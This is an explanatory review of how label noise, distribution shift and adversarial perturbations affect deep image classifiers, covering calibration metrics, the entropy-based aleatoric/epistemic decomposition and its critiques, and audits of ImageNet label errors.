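# How flawed data, changing conditions and deliberate attacks degrade deep image classifiers, and which uncertainty estimates respond

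## What uncertainty means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A traffic-sign classifier might choose among forty signs, and a medical one between "tumour" and "no tumour". Deep classifiers have many layers of computation between the pixels and the answer. Engineers train the network by showing it labelled images and adjusting the numbers inside those layers so that the right label gets more probability. The trained network returns a probability for every class for any image of the right size, even if the image is blurred, someone has tampered with it, or it shows none of the classes. Researchers study uncertainty in classifiers to work out how far to trust the answer in each of these cases.

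### From pixels to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose the classes are "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier chooses "stop". Its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it chooses, is about 84%.

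The formula guarantees that the probabilities are positive and sum to one, but not that the classifier gets 84% of such images right. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a class can get a high probability even when no class fits. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of a bird. The bird's features match "cat" badly, but if they match "dog" even worse, most of the probability goes to "cat".

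Training adds a second distortion because it can inflate confidence. Doubling the logits above to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the chosen class the same but raises confidence from 84% to 98%. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right label, so if the image does show a stop sign, this change cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, higher confidence can still lower the loss. In the paper's experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the network's probabilities became less reliable late in training even as its accuracy improved. The loss on test images rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

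Softmax confidence has some value as an uncertainty estimate because it often drops on unfamiliar images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why. Training tunes the later layers to the features that separate the known classes. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of those features, or to contain them in odd combinations, so the final layer responds weakly and the softmax output flattens. The method fails mostly when an unfamiliar image produces the same final-layer features as a familiar one. This failure is narrower than the common picture of a network whose confidence keeps growing away from its training data, although many networks provably behave that way if pixel values can be scaled up without limit.

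### Three families of sources

A source of uncertainty is what causes the doubt or the error. The sources that matter for image classifiers fall into three families.

Flawed data is the most ordinary of the three problems. An annotator may label a photograph of a stop sign "yield", or a photograph may have so few pixels that speed limits of 30 and 80 look the same. Conditions can also change, as when a classifier trained on clear-weather photographs has to classify a stop sign in fog. In a deliberate attack, someone might put stickers on a stop sign, chosen so that the classifier returns "speed limit" while drivers still see a stop sign. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation.

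Gawlikowski and colleagues instead classify the causes of uncertainty by the stage at which they arise. They list five causes and assign each to "data uncertainty" or "model uncertainty", their terms for the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty defined below.

| Cause in the survey | What it covers | Kind assigned | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability in real-world situations | Changes in light, clutter, size or shape since training | Model | Changed conditions |
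| Error and noise in measurement systems | Low resolution, sensor noise, motion, false labels | Data | Flawed data, and some changed conditions such as camera motion |
| Errors in the model structure | For example, too few or too many parameters | Model | None |
| Errors in the training procedure | Batch size, stopping rule, random starting point, unbalanced training data | Model | Flawed data, where bad labels or thin coverage spoil training |
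| Errors caused by unknown data | A bird given to a cat-and-dog network | Model | Changed conditions, at the extreme |

The table has no row for attacks. Gawlikowski and colleagues elsewhere list vulnerability to attack among the obstacles that keep neural networks out of safety-critical work, and they trace those obstacles mainly to uncertainty in the data or gaps in what the network has learned. The sticker-covered sign probably belongs in several rows. It is an unusual input, like the foggy sign, but the attacker picked the stickers to exploit weaknesses left by the network's structure and training. Fog isn't chosen to exploit those weaknesses, so accuracy in fog is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. The rows on structure and training matter for fog too, because two networks trained on the same photographs can lose different amounts of accuracy in the same weather.

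The foggy stop sign is a case of covariate shift, in which the images look different from the training images but the right label for each scene stays the same. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, contrast this with a shift in the relationship between input and output, as would happen if a country gave an old sign a new meaning. The bird is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, and no answer on the cat-and-dog list is right. Some researchers call any shifted image OOD, including a blurred photograph of a dog. The difference matters in practice because a classifier can still label the blurred dog correctly, while the best it can do with the bird is decline to answer.

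Shifts are also hard to notice in a deployed system. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, observe that the true label is usually missing at the moment of prediction. Without labels, operators cannot measure the loss of accuracy directly and have to rely on an uncertainty estimate instead.

### Whether more data would help

Researchers also classify uncertainty by whether training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data one collects, because the image itself fits several labels. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. Their example is a digit classifier that receives a picture of clothing.

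Disagreement among annotators is often the most visible sign of aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues note that dataset builders who collect several labels per image often keep only the majority label. A training set built this way labels the halfway digit 1, with no record that annotators disagreed.

Uncertainty is epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric otherwise, so flawed data and changed conditions can each cause either kind. A second annotator can correct the mistaken click on "yield", but no number of extra photographs at the same resolution will separate the 30 from the 80. Thin fog leaves the eight-sided outline visible, and foggy training photographs could teach a classifier to use it, but thick fog hides the sign, so the image fits several labels. To a driver, the stickered sign still has one right label, so the uncertainty about it is mostly epistemic, whatever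 confidence the classifier reports.

Baan and colleagues argue for the same separation in text generation, and their point also applies to image classification. Variation in human responses counts as a data problem, and many researchers would call it irreducible, yet clearer instructions to annotators can reduce it. The literature uses the word "source" loosely, for both sources and kinds of uncertainty. For instance, *Quantifying Uncertainty from Different Sources in Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Khoshsirat, 2020) uses it for model, data and distributional uncertainty, which are closer to kinds.

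The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the system measures. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is pure chance to an observer with no other information but would be predictable to someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that engineers can lower aleatoric uncertainty by measuring additional features. For example, a sign that is unreadable in one camera's image may be readable in an image from a second, closer camera.

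More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this with a small constructed problem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, a single-author preprint. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden bit. In a second region, the label equals the hidden bit. After a billion examples from the first region, a model still has only even odds of predicting a label in the second correctly, but one example from the second region reveals the bit. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes.

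For the foggy sign, this means another million clear-weather photographs may do very little. The construction is extreme because it rules out any carry-over between regions, while real classifiers do learn things in sunshine that help in fog. Young also shows that the problem eases once even a small share of the training data comes from the second region, though the number of samples needed then grows in inverse proportion to that share. If only one training photograph in 10,000 shows fog, a classifier will learn about it slowly from ordinary data collection. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) attaches a similar condition to the textbook claim that more data removes epistemic uncertainty: this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data that covers the range of possible inputs, and only if the model is flexible enough.

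These verbal definitions are enough for interpreting experiments, but researchers disagree on how to define epistemic uncertainty formally. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), they have variously defined it using the density of the training data, information and variance, and these quantities need not agree.

### Measuring whether the doubt is any good

An uncertainty quantification (UQ) method assigns a measure of doubt to a classifier's prediction. The simplest example is softmax confidence, where low confidence means high doubt. Three metrics are common in tests of these methods, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

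**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Among 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If a classifier has a mean confidence of 90% on 100 images and gets 70 of them right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Guo and colleagues summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps weighted by the number of images:

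ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

If we add a second bin of 300 images to the 100 above, with a mean confidence of 60% and 180 classified correctly, its accuracy is also 60% and it has no gap. The ECE over all 400 images is then 100/400 × 20 + 300/400 × 0, or 5 points. This average can hide a large gap in one bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is still 20 points here.

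ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot distinguish an overconfident classifier from an underconfident one. In 2017 the typical fault was overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 was well above its accuracy, while a small five-layer network of 1990s design was well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models instead tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, when the test images resemble the training images. More accurate models were not better calibrated there. A ConvNeXt model reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4 points, and a Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with 3.8 points. All these figures are for images similar to the training data, so calibration on images with fog or stickers must be tested separately.

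A classifier can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't help a user identify its mistakes. If it assigns 80% confidence to every prediction and 80% of them are right, its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong predictions have the same confidence.

**Selective prediction** tests for that clue directly by letting the classifier decline the images with the highest uncertainty. Suppose it gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong. If it declines the 200 most uncertain images and 120 of those were errors, 80 errors remain among 800 answers, and the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. Declining 200 images at random would remove about 40 errors and leave the rate at about 20%. A perfect uncertainty estimate would remove all 200 errors. However, the classifier also declined 80 images that it had right, and a person or another system has to handle all 200 declined images.

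**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. It does not depend on how many images the classifier declines. The same 1,000 images, 200 misclassified and 800 correctly classified, form 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. If the misclassified image has the higher score in 120,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This matches the example above, where the AUROC is exactly 0.75 if the uncertainty scores are no better than chance within the declined group and within the answered group.

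Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a method spots unfamiliar images, comparing pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. Pearce and colleagues found that plain softmax confidence achieves an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on this task, depending on the dataset and the network, and that purpose-built modifications typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Plain softmax confidence is therefore a fairly strong baseline for any new UQ method. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier whose confidence ranges from 97% to 99% can have an excellent AUROC and still be badly overconfident.

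### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof holds for every classifier that meets its assumptions, but it is hard to know whether a real network meets them. A label audit, in which people recheck the labels of an existing dataset, gives an error rate for that dataset. Simulated corruptions, where software adds noise, blur or fog to a clean image, allow an exact before-and-after comparison on thousands of images, though the simulated fog may not resemble real fog. Photographs taken under controlled light and camera settings show how a real lens and sensor affect accuracy, usually for a limited set of objects. Rendered scenes and video can isolate the effect of viewpoint, motion or weather on a single object. Rendered scenes allow the most control, while video is the most realistic. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if it fails, other attacks may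 still succeed. Reports from products in use show that a failure happened outside the laboratory, but they rarely establish its cause or frequency.

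## What theory says about separating kinds of uncertainty

A single list of class probabilities does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, gives the example of a weather forecaster who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best estimate based on little data. A classifier that gives "stop" and "yield" 50% each could be in either position. The usual remedy is to check whether several predictions for the same image agree, for example those from networks trained from different random starting points.

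### The entropy decomposition

The standard method measures doubt by entropy. If a prediction p gives probabilities p(1) to p(K) to K classes, its entropy is

H(p) = −[p(1) log₂ p(1) + … + p(K) log₂ p(K)]

Entropy is measured here in bits. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, a 99/1 prediction has about 0.08 bits, and a 100/0 prediction has 0 bits.

Now let N models make predictions p₁ to p_N for one image, and let p̄ be the average of those predictions, class by class. Then

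H(p̄) = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)] / N + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and I, the mutual information between the class and the choice of model, represents epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) argues that fixing one model removes any doubt about which model is right, so the entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Nobody knows which model to fix, so the formula averages over all of them.

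Mutual information is the expected drop in doubt about the class from learning which model is right. It also measures disagreement:

I = [KL(p₁‖p̄) + … + KL(p_N‖p̄)] / N

Here KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over classes of p(k) log₂[p(k)/q(k)]. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more, so I is zero only when all the models make the same prediction. In the full Bayesian version, the average runs over every possible setting of the network's parameters, weighted by its probability given the training data. Nobody can compute that average for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with a handful of models.

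Two models and two classes are enough to show how the formula behaves:

| Predictions | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One 99/1, the other 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Both 99/1, for the wrong class | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in both of the first two rows, so the formula needs each model's separate prediction to distinguish them. When the models each give 99% to a different class, nearly all the uncertainty is about which model to trust. When both give 99% to the same wrong class, the formula yields almost no uncertainty. It would yield the same values if that class were right, so it can't detect an error that the models share.

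### Why sources and kinds do not match

Fog can raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It hides part of a stop sign, which pushes every model's prediction towards 50/50 and raises the aleatoric term. If the training photographs contained no fog, the models may also disagree with each other, which raises the epistemic term. Fog can't be inferred from these two values alone, because a blurred or badly lit photograph could produce the same ones.

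An attack can produce any of the three rows. Stickers that make both models predict "speed limit" produce the shared error, and stickers that fool only one model produce the disagreement. The doubt about a stickered sign is mostly epistemic, but the epistemic term can still be zero.

The effect of flawed labels similarly depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If annotators mislabel a fifth of the stop signs at random, networks that match the label frequencies will give "stop" a probability of about 80%. This uncertainty is counted as aleatoric, although relabelling would remove it. If the annotators mislabel every sign of one design in the same way, the networks will probably all learn the mistake and show little uncertainty of either kind.

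Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, tested how the two terms respond to different changes in the data. They shrank images of handwritten digits and small photographs to 3 × 3 pixels, and further in some tests. The aleatoric term rose, but in most cases the epistemic term stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed.

They also trained networks to separate tall rectangles from wide ones. Near-squares fit both labels, so the uncertainty about them should be aleatoric, and the results from an ensemble of ten networks roughly matched this expectation. A Laplace approximation, which derives several predictions from one trained network, assigned most of the uncertainty about the same shapes to the epistemic term. On irregular polygons, which belong to neither class, the Laplace approximation raised almost only the epistemic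 term, while the ensemble raised both. The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the method as well as the image.

Some of the overlap between the two terms comes from the data. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that ImageNet has relatively few images in regions where the labels are ambiguous, so models also learn less about those regions. This explains only part of the strong correlation they measured between the two terms.

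### Objections that exact computation would not remove

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that measures of each kind of uncertainty ought to have, and prove that the standard terms lack several of them. Their central example is a learner with no training data that treats every value of θ, the probability that an image belongs to the first of two classes, as equally likely. The standard formula gives this learner 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. One would expect the uncertainty to be epistemic, because treating all values of θ as equally likely is a common way to represent complete ignorance.

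Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the distribution over θ puts half its probability on exactly 0 and half on exactly 1. That distribution already implies that the image has one definite label. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

They also object to the aleatoric term and to adding it to the epistemic term. The ignorant learner's 0.72 bits is an average over its beliefs, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero for the sum to hold, even when the image is ambiguous. By this argument, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should start low and rise towards the true value as training data is added. But when Wimmer and colleagues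 increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available examples, the estimate started high and fell in three of four cases.

How damaging this is depends on which properties one accepts. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) revises the requirement that epistemic uncertainty be greatest when every value of θ is equally likely. In its version, epistemic uncertainty is greatest when every θ still considered possible makes one label certain, but which label is as ambiguous as possible. Mutual information meets this revised requirement when there are two classes. The choice between the requirements depends on whether complete ignorance means not knowing the label, or not even knowing whether the image has a definite label. The revised requirement seems reasonable for clear photographs of traffic signs, and less so for medical scans on which experts disagree.

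*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to the criticism by replacing the measures with ones computed separately for each class. As *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes them, the epistemic part for a class is the variance of its probability across the models. For the models that disagree at 99/1 and 1/99, that variance is about 0.24 out of a total of 0.25, so the split is close to the one entropy gives. The result for the ignorant learner is little better than with entropy, because the variance of θ is 1/12 out of a total of 1/4. Two-thirds of the learner's uncertainty still counts as aleatoric, so changing from entropy to variance doesn't meet the original objection.

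Mutual information also conflicts with the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data removes. In Young's hidden-bit problem, all the uncertainty counts as epistemic under mutual information, yet no amount of further data from the training region reduces it. Young proves that no classification can match both mutual information and the textbook definition. He accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" only means reducible in principle, by some data, but then what counts as epistemic depends on which data one is allowed to collect. He adds that much software still relies on the stricter definition, for instance by requesting more images of the same sort when epistemic uncertainty is high.

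Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after infinite data, and the average entropy in the formula, which can all differ. The paper instead defines uncertainty for a particular decision, as the loss expected under the model's probabilities when the best available action is chosen. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label has a loss of 0, a 50/50 prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a 99/1 prediction has 0.01. Other loss functions lead to entropy or variance. The reducible part is the amount by which this uncertainty is expected to fall under a stated plan for collecting data.

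In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) extend this approach and use it to answer the demand for axioms. In their account, the choice of loss determines the measure of uncertainty, so measures based on entropy and variance disagree because they rest on different losses. This explains well why there are so many measures, but it doesn't show that mutual information captures ignorance, and it leaves people to argue about which loss to choose.

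Their derivation also includes a bias term that the standard formula omits. With logarithmic loss, the expected risk is the sum of the usual aleatoric and epistemic terms and this bias, KL(p̄‖truth). The bias measures how far the average prediction lies from the correct probabilities, so it cannot be computed without knowing them. Suppose both models predict 99/1 and the correct probabilities are 1/99. The aleatoric term is 0.08 bits, the epistemic term is 0, and the bias is about 6.5 bits, which is nearly all the risk.

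Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, reach a similar result by a different derivation. They start from the mismatch between the model that makes the prediction and the unknown true model, and derive nine measures by using different stand-ins for each. One of the nine is the standard formula, which uses the models' average prediction in place of the true model's, and this doesn't work when the models share an error.

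Comparing the models with one another also fails to reveal an error they share. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes the average divergence between pairs of models, which is never smaller than mutual information. For the two models that disagree, it is 3.25 bits instead of 0.92, but for two models with the same wrong prediction, it is still zero. Any measure computed only from the predictions has this limit, since two correct models could make exactly the same predictions. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), however, argues that epistemic estimates can be trustworthy locally if they meet a condition stronger than ordinary calibration. Checking calibration requires labels, which are usually missing once a classifier is in use.

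### Objections that depend on approximation

Some of the trouble comes from using a few models in place of the full Bayesian average. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small set of predictions cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If two models each give 100% to one class, total uncertainty is 0 bits when they agree and 1 bit when they disagree. For any total in between, at least one model must be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

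For example, suppose one model gives "stop" a probability of 100% and another gives it 90%. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which only 0.05 is epistemic, and that is the largest epistemic part possible for two models with two classes and that total. Highly confident models therefore must show more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty unless they disagree sharply. With N models, this restriction applies only where aleatoric uncertainty is below 1/N bits, so the upper limit of the affected range falls from 0.5 bits with two models to 0.1 with ten. The exact boundary depends on a conjecture that Christensen and colleagues prove only for two classes.

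A small ensemble also underestimates mutual information on average, even if its members are a fair sample of the possible models. The average of a few predictions tends to lie closer to those predictions than the true average does, so the disagreement looks smaller than it is. Christensen and colleagues correct for much of this bias by recomputing the total with each model left out in turn. Adding models helps with both problems but requires more training and computation.

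Network size has the opposite effect. In tests on small photographs and handwritten digits, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks (up to about 41 million parameters), although those networks were better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Christensen and colleagues regard the geometric limit as only one cause of the fall. Another possible cause is that a large network already averages over many internal variants, so separately trained copies disagree less.

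The choice of models in an ensemble matters as much as their number. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mutual information requires a probability distribution over the network's parameters. An ordinary ensemble provides only the spread that results from its random starting points and training.

Young shows how far estimated epistemic uncertainty can be from the true value, using a version of the hidden-bit problem in which the bit predicts the label 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. During training, the estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005, because training drove every network towards the same 50/50 prediction. The uncertainty then looks entirely aleatoric, although more than half of it is epistemic. This result applies to predictors for which training determines a single best answer.

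Young analyses a second case, linear models with more parameters than training examples, which is closer to image ensembles trained once on one dataset. These models disagree because some randomness from their starting values remains after training. Doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the variance between models, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty is. Real networks are not linear and probably fall between the two cases.

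Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as an estimate of how much a model's uncertainty would fall after infinite further data. Even with exact Bayesian calculation, this estimate can be wrong, because it relies on data simulated from the model, and the simulation is poor when the model has been trained on few examples. In simple problems where they could compute everything exactly, the estimate was sometimes far off, and the error shrank as real data accumulated. Mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next example would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. That may explain why it works well for choosing which images to label next, the decomposition's first proposed use in machine learning.

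### What only measurement can settle

The theory shows that two networks can make the same error in fog or under attack, but not how often trained networks do. It also does not determine the scale of the uncertainty estimates. For the same images of irregular polygons, the Laplace method gave a total uncertainty roughly five times that of the ensemble.

A method for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty can be checked directly only on problems where the correct split is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 partly synthetic datasets for this purpose in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, though they note that no definition of the two kinds is universally accepted. Nobody knows the correct split for a photograph of a real sign in fog, so researchers use substitutes, such as annotator disagreement for aleatoric uncertainty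 and success at detecting unfamiliar images for epistemic uncertainty.

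## Label audits and controlled label noise: uncertainty in the data

Annotators can disagree about an image for several reasons, only some of which make the uncertainty aleatoric. One annotator may have clicked the wrong label, or the image may be ambiguous, so that several labels are defensible. A dataset can also have too few examples of a class for a network to learn it, even if every label is right.

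### What more data can cure

Collecting more images of a rare class reduces the epistemic uncertainty caused by scarce data, but it does not make ambiguous images clearer. Fifty labels for a blurred animal show how annotators divide between "cat" and "dog", but they do not settle which it is, because every annotator sees the same blurred image. Other images are ambiguous only because the dataset allows one label per image. A photograph of a hammer beside a screwdriver clearly shows both tools, and the ambiguity disappears if the dataset accepts both labels.

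With enough training examples, a network can learn the correct classes despite random label errors, but only relabelling removes a systematic error that all the annotators make. In a test set, even random errors persist, because a larger set labelled the same way contains the same share of them.

The risk of a label error also varies from image to image. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025) give the example of satellite images that mix agricultural and arable land, which are harder to label than images of forest.

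### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten common test sets, six of them image datasets. Checking every label in a large dataset is expensive, so they used classifiers to choose which ones to check. They flagged an image if a classifier that had not trained on its label gave that label a low probability and another label a high one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged image and chose between the original label, the classifier's label, both and neither. For two of the largest datasets, they reviewed only a sample of the flagged images. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone.

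The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets. It was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). It was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images, for the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. Only about half of these 2,916 images had a plainly wrong label. A majority of workers preferred the classifier's label for 1,428, saw both classes in 597 and saw neither in 293. They reached no majority on the other 598.

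These rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged images. To estimate what the audit missed, experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, spending about 13 times as long on each image as the crowd workers had. They found that the original label was wrong, or was not the only right one, for 16% of the unflagged images. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the true error rate is closer to 20%.

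Many of the errors come from how the ImageNet team collected labels. They searched the internet for a class name and asked annotators whether each image showed that class. An annotator asked only about the label "quill" may accept a picture of a feather boa. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) therefore had annotators choose among several candidate labels for 10,000 of the validation images.

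Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, similarly reassessed the labels of the whole validation set. Six classifiers together proposed about seven labels per image. If all six agreed with the original label, it was kept without further checks. Five people judged every proposed label for the remaining 24,889 images, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to raters who erred more often. The result, ImageNet-ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues discarded the other 3,163 images because none of their proposed labels was accepted. The original label is among the accepted ones for 90.0% of the images they kept.

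The newest audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the prominent objects in each of the 50,000 images and rewrote class definitions that did not match the pictures. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. The 12% includes that 3.8%, so about 8% of the images had a wrong label even though one of the classes would have been correct.

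| Audit of ImageNet's validation images | Images people checked | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers | 5,440 | Fewer than three of five chose the original label alone | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, with expert review | A further check of 1,934 | As above, plus unflagged images where experts did not choose the original label alone | About 20% |
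| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 | Original label not among the accepted ones | 10.0% of images kept |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Original label not among the valid ones, or no class fits | About 12% |

Much of the gap between 20% and 12% comes from different definitions of a label error. Applying the experts' rates to the flagged and unflagged images suggests that about 5% of ImageNet images show the classifier's class instead of the original one, 4% show neither, and 10% show both. If an image shows both, its original label is incomplete but not wrong. Not counting these images as errors lowers the experts' estimate of the label error rate to about 9%.

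Audits also miss errors that reviewers cannot recognise. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues corrected the label only after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A majority vote among untrained workers would probably have missed this error. Volkov's trained annotators also made mistakes. On a set of hard images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted or adopted its answer about half the time.

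Using classifiers to select images for checking cannot expose mistakes that the classifiers share, a weakness that also affects comparisons between members of an ensemble. Volkov and colleagues found that when two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer for an image, that answer contradicted the new label about 4.7% of the time. By the same comparison, they estimated that several newer test sets built on ImageNet's class list contain hundreds of wrong labels each, including at least 433 among the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A. Test sets that add noise or blur to the original ImageNet photographs inherit the original label errors.

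### When several answers are defensible

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured how much people disagreed about the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 per image. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard even for people. Participants chose one of ten labels as quickly and accurately as they could, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed checks with obvious images.

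They then trained eight types of network on these images, once with the usual single label and once with the full spread of human answers. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, the networks averaged 83.5% accuracy with single labels and 84.5% with the human answers. On a harder set of photographs from related classes, such as zebras for "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Confidence improved more than accuracy, as networks trained on the human answers were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

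Training with one label per image at a time keeps much of the benefit of training on the full spread of human answers, as long as each label is drawn at random from those answers. For the VGG network, the loss measured against held-out human answers was 0.34 with the full spread, 0.35 with random draws and 0.71 with the standard CIFAR-10 labels alone. Dataset builders who keep only the majority answer therefore discard information that a network could use.

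The spread of human labels in CIFAR-10H reflects hasty clicks as well as real doubt, and a larger version of the same photograph would settle many of the disagreements, so the spread is not a pure measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It is still one of the few direct references for ambiguity, and researchers use it to score uncertainty methods.

### How wrong test labels distort a score

Suppose a share e of the test labels in a problem with K classes is wrong. If the errors fall evenly on the other classes and are independent of the classifier's mistakes, a classifier with true accuracy a gets

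measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e / (K − 1)

The first term covers correct predictions on correctly labelled images, and the second covers wrong predictions that match a wrong label. With 10 classes, a true accuracy of 95% and 6% of labels flipped, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06/9, or about 89.3%, compared with 94% for a perfect classifier.

The same errors distort measured calibration. A mean confidence of 95% would match the classifier's true accuracy, but the classifier would appear overconfident by 5.7 points when scored against the flawed labels. Lowering its confidence to fit the measured accuracy would make its actual calibration worse.

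Independent label errors lower every score without changing the expected ranking of classifiers, but errors that a classifier can learn to imitate can change the ranking. For example, suppose a second classifier repeats half of the 6% of labels that are wrong and also misclassifies some correctly labeled images, equal to 5% of the whole set. Its true accuracy is 92%, and its measured accuracy is also 92% because it gets credit for the errors it repeats. It would therefore rank above the better classifier, which measured 89.3%.

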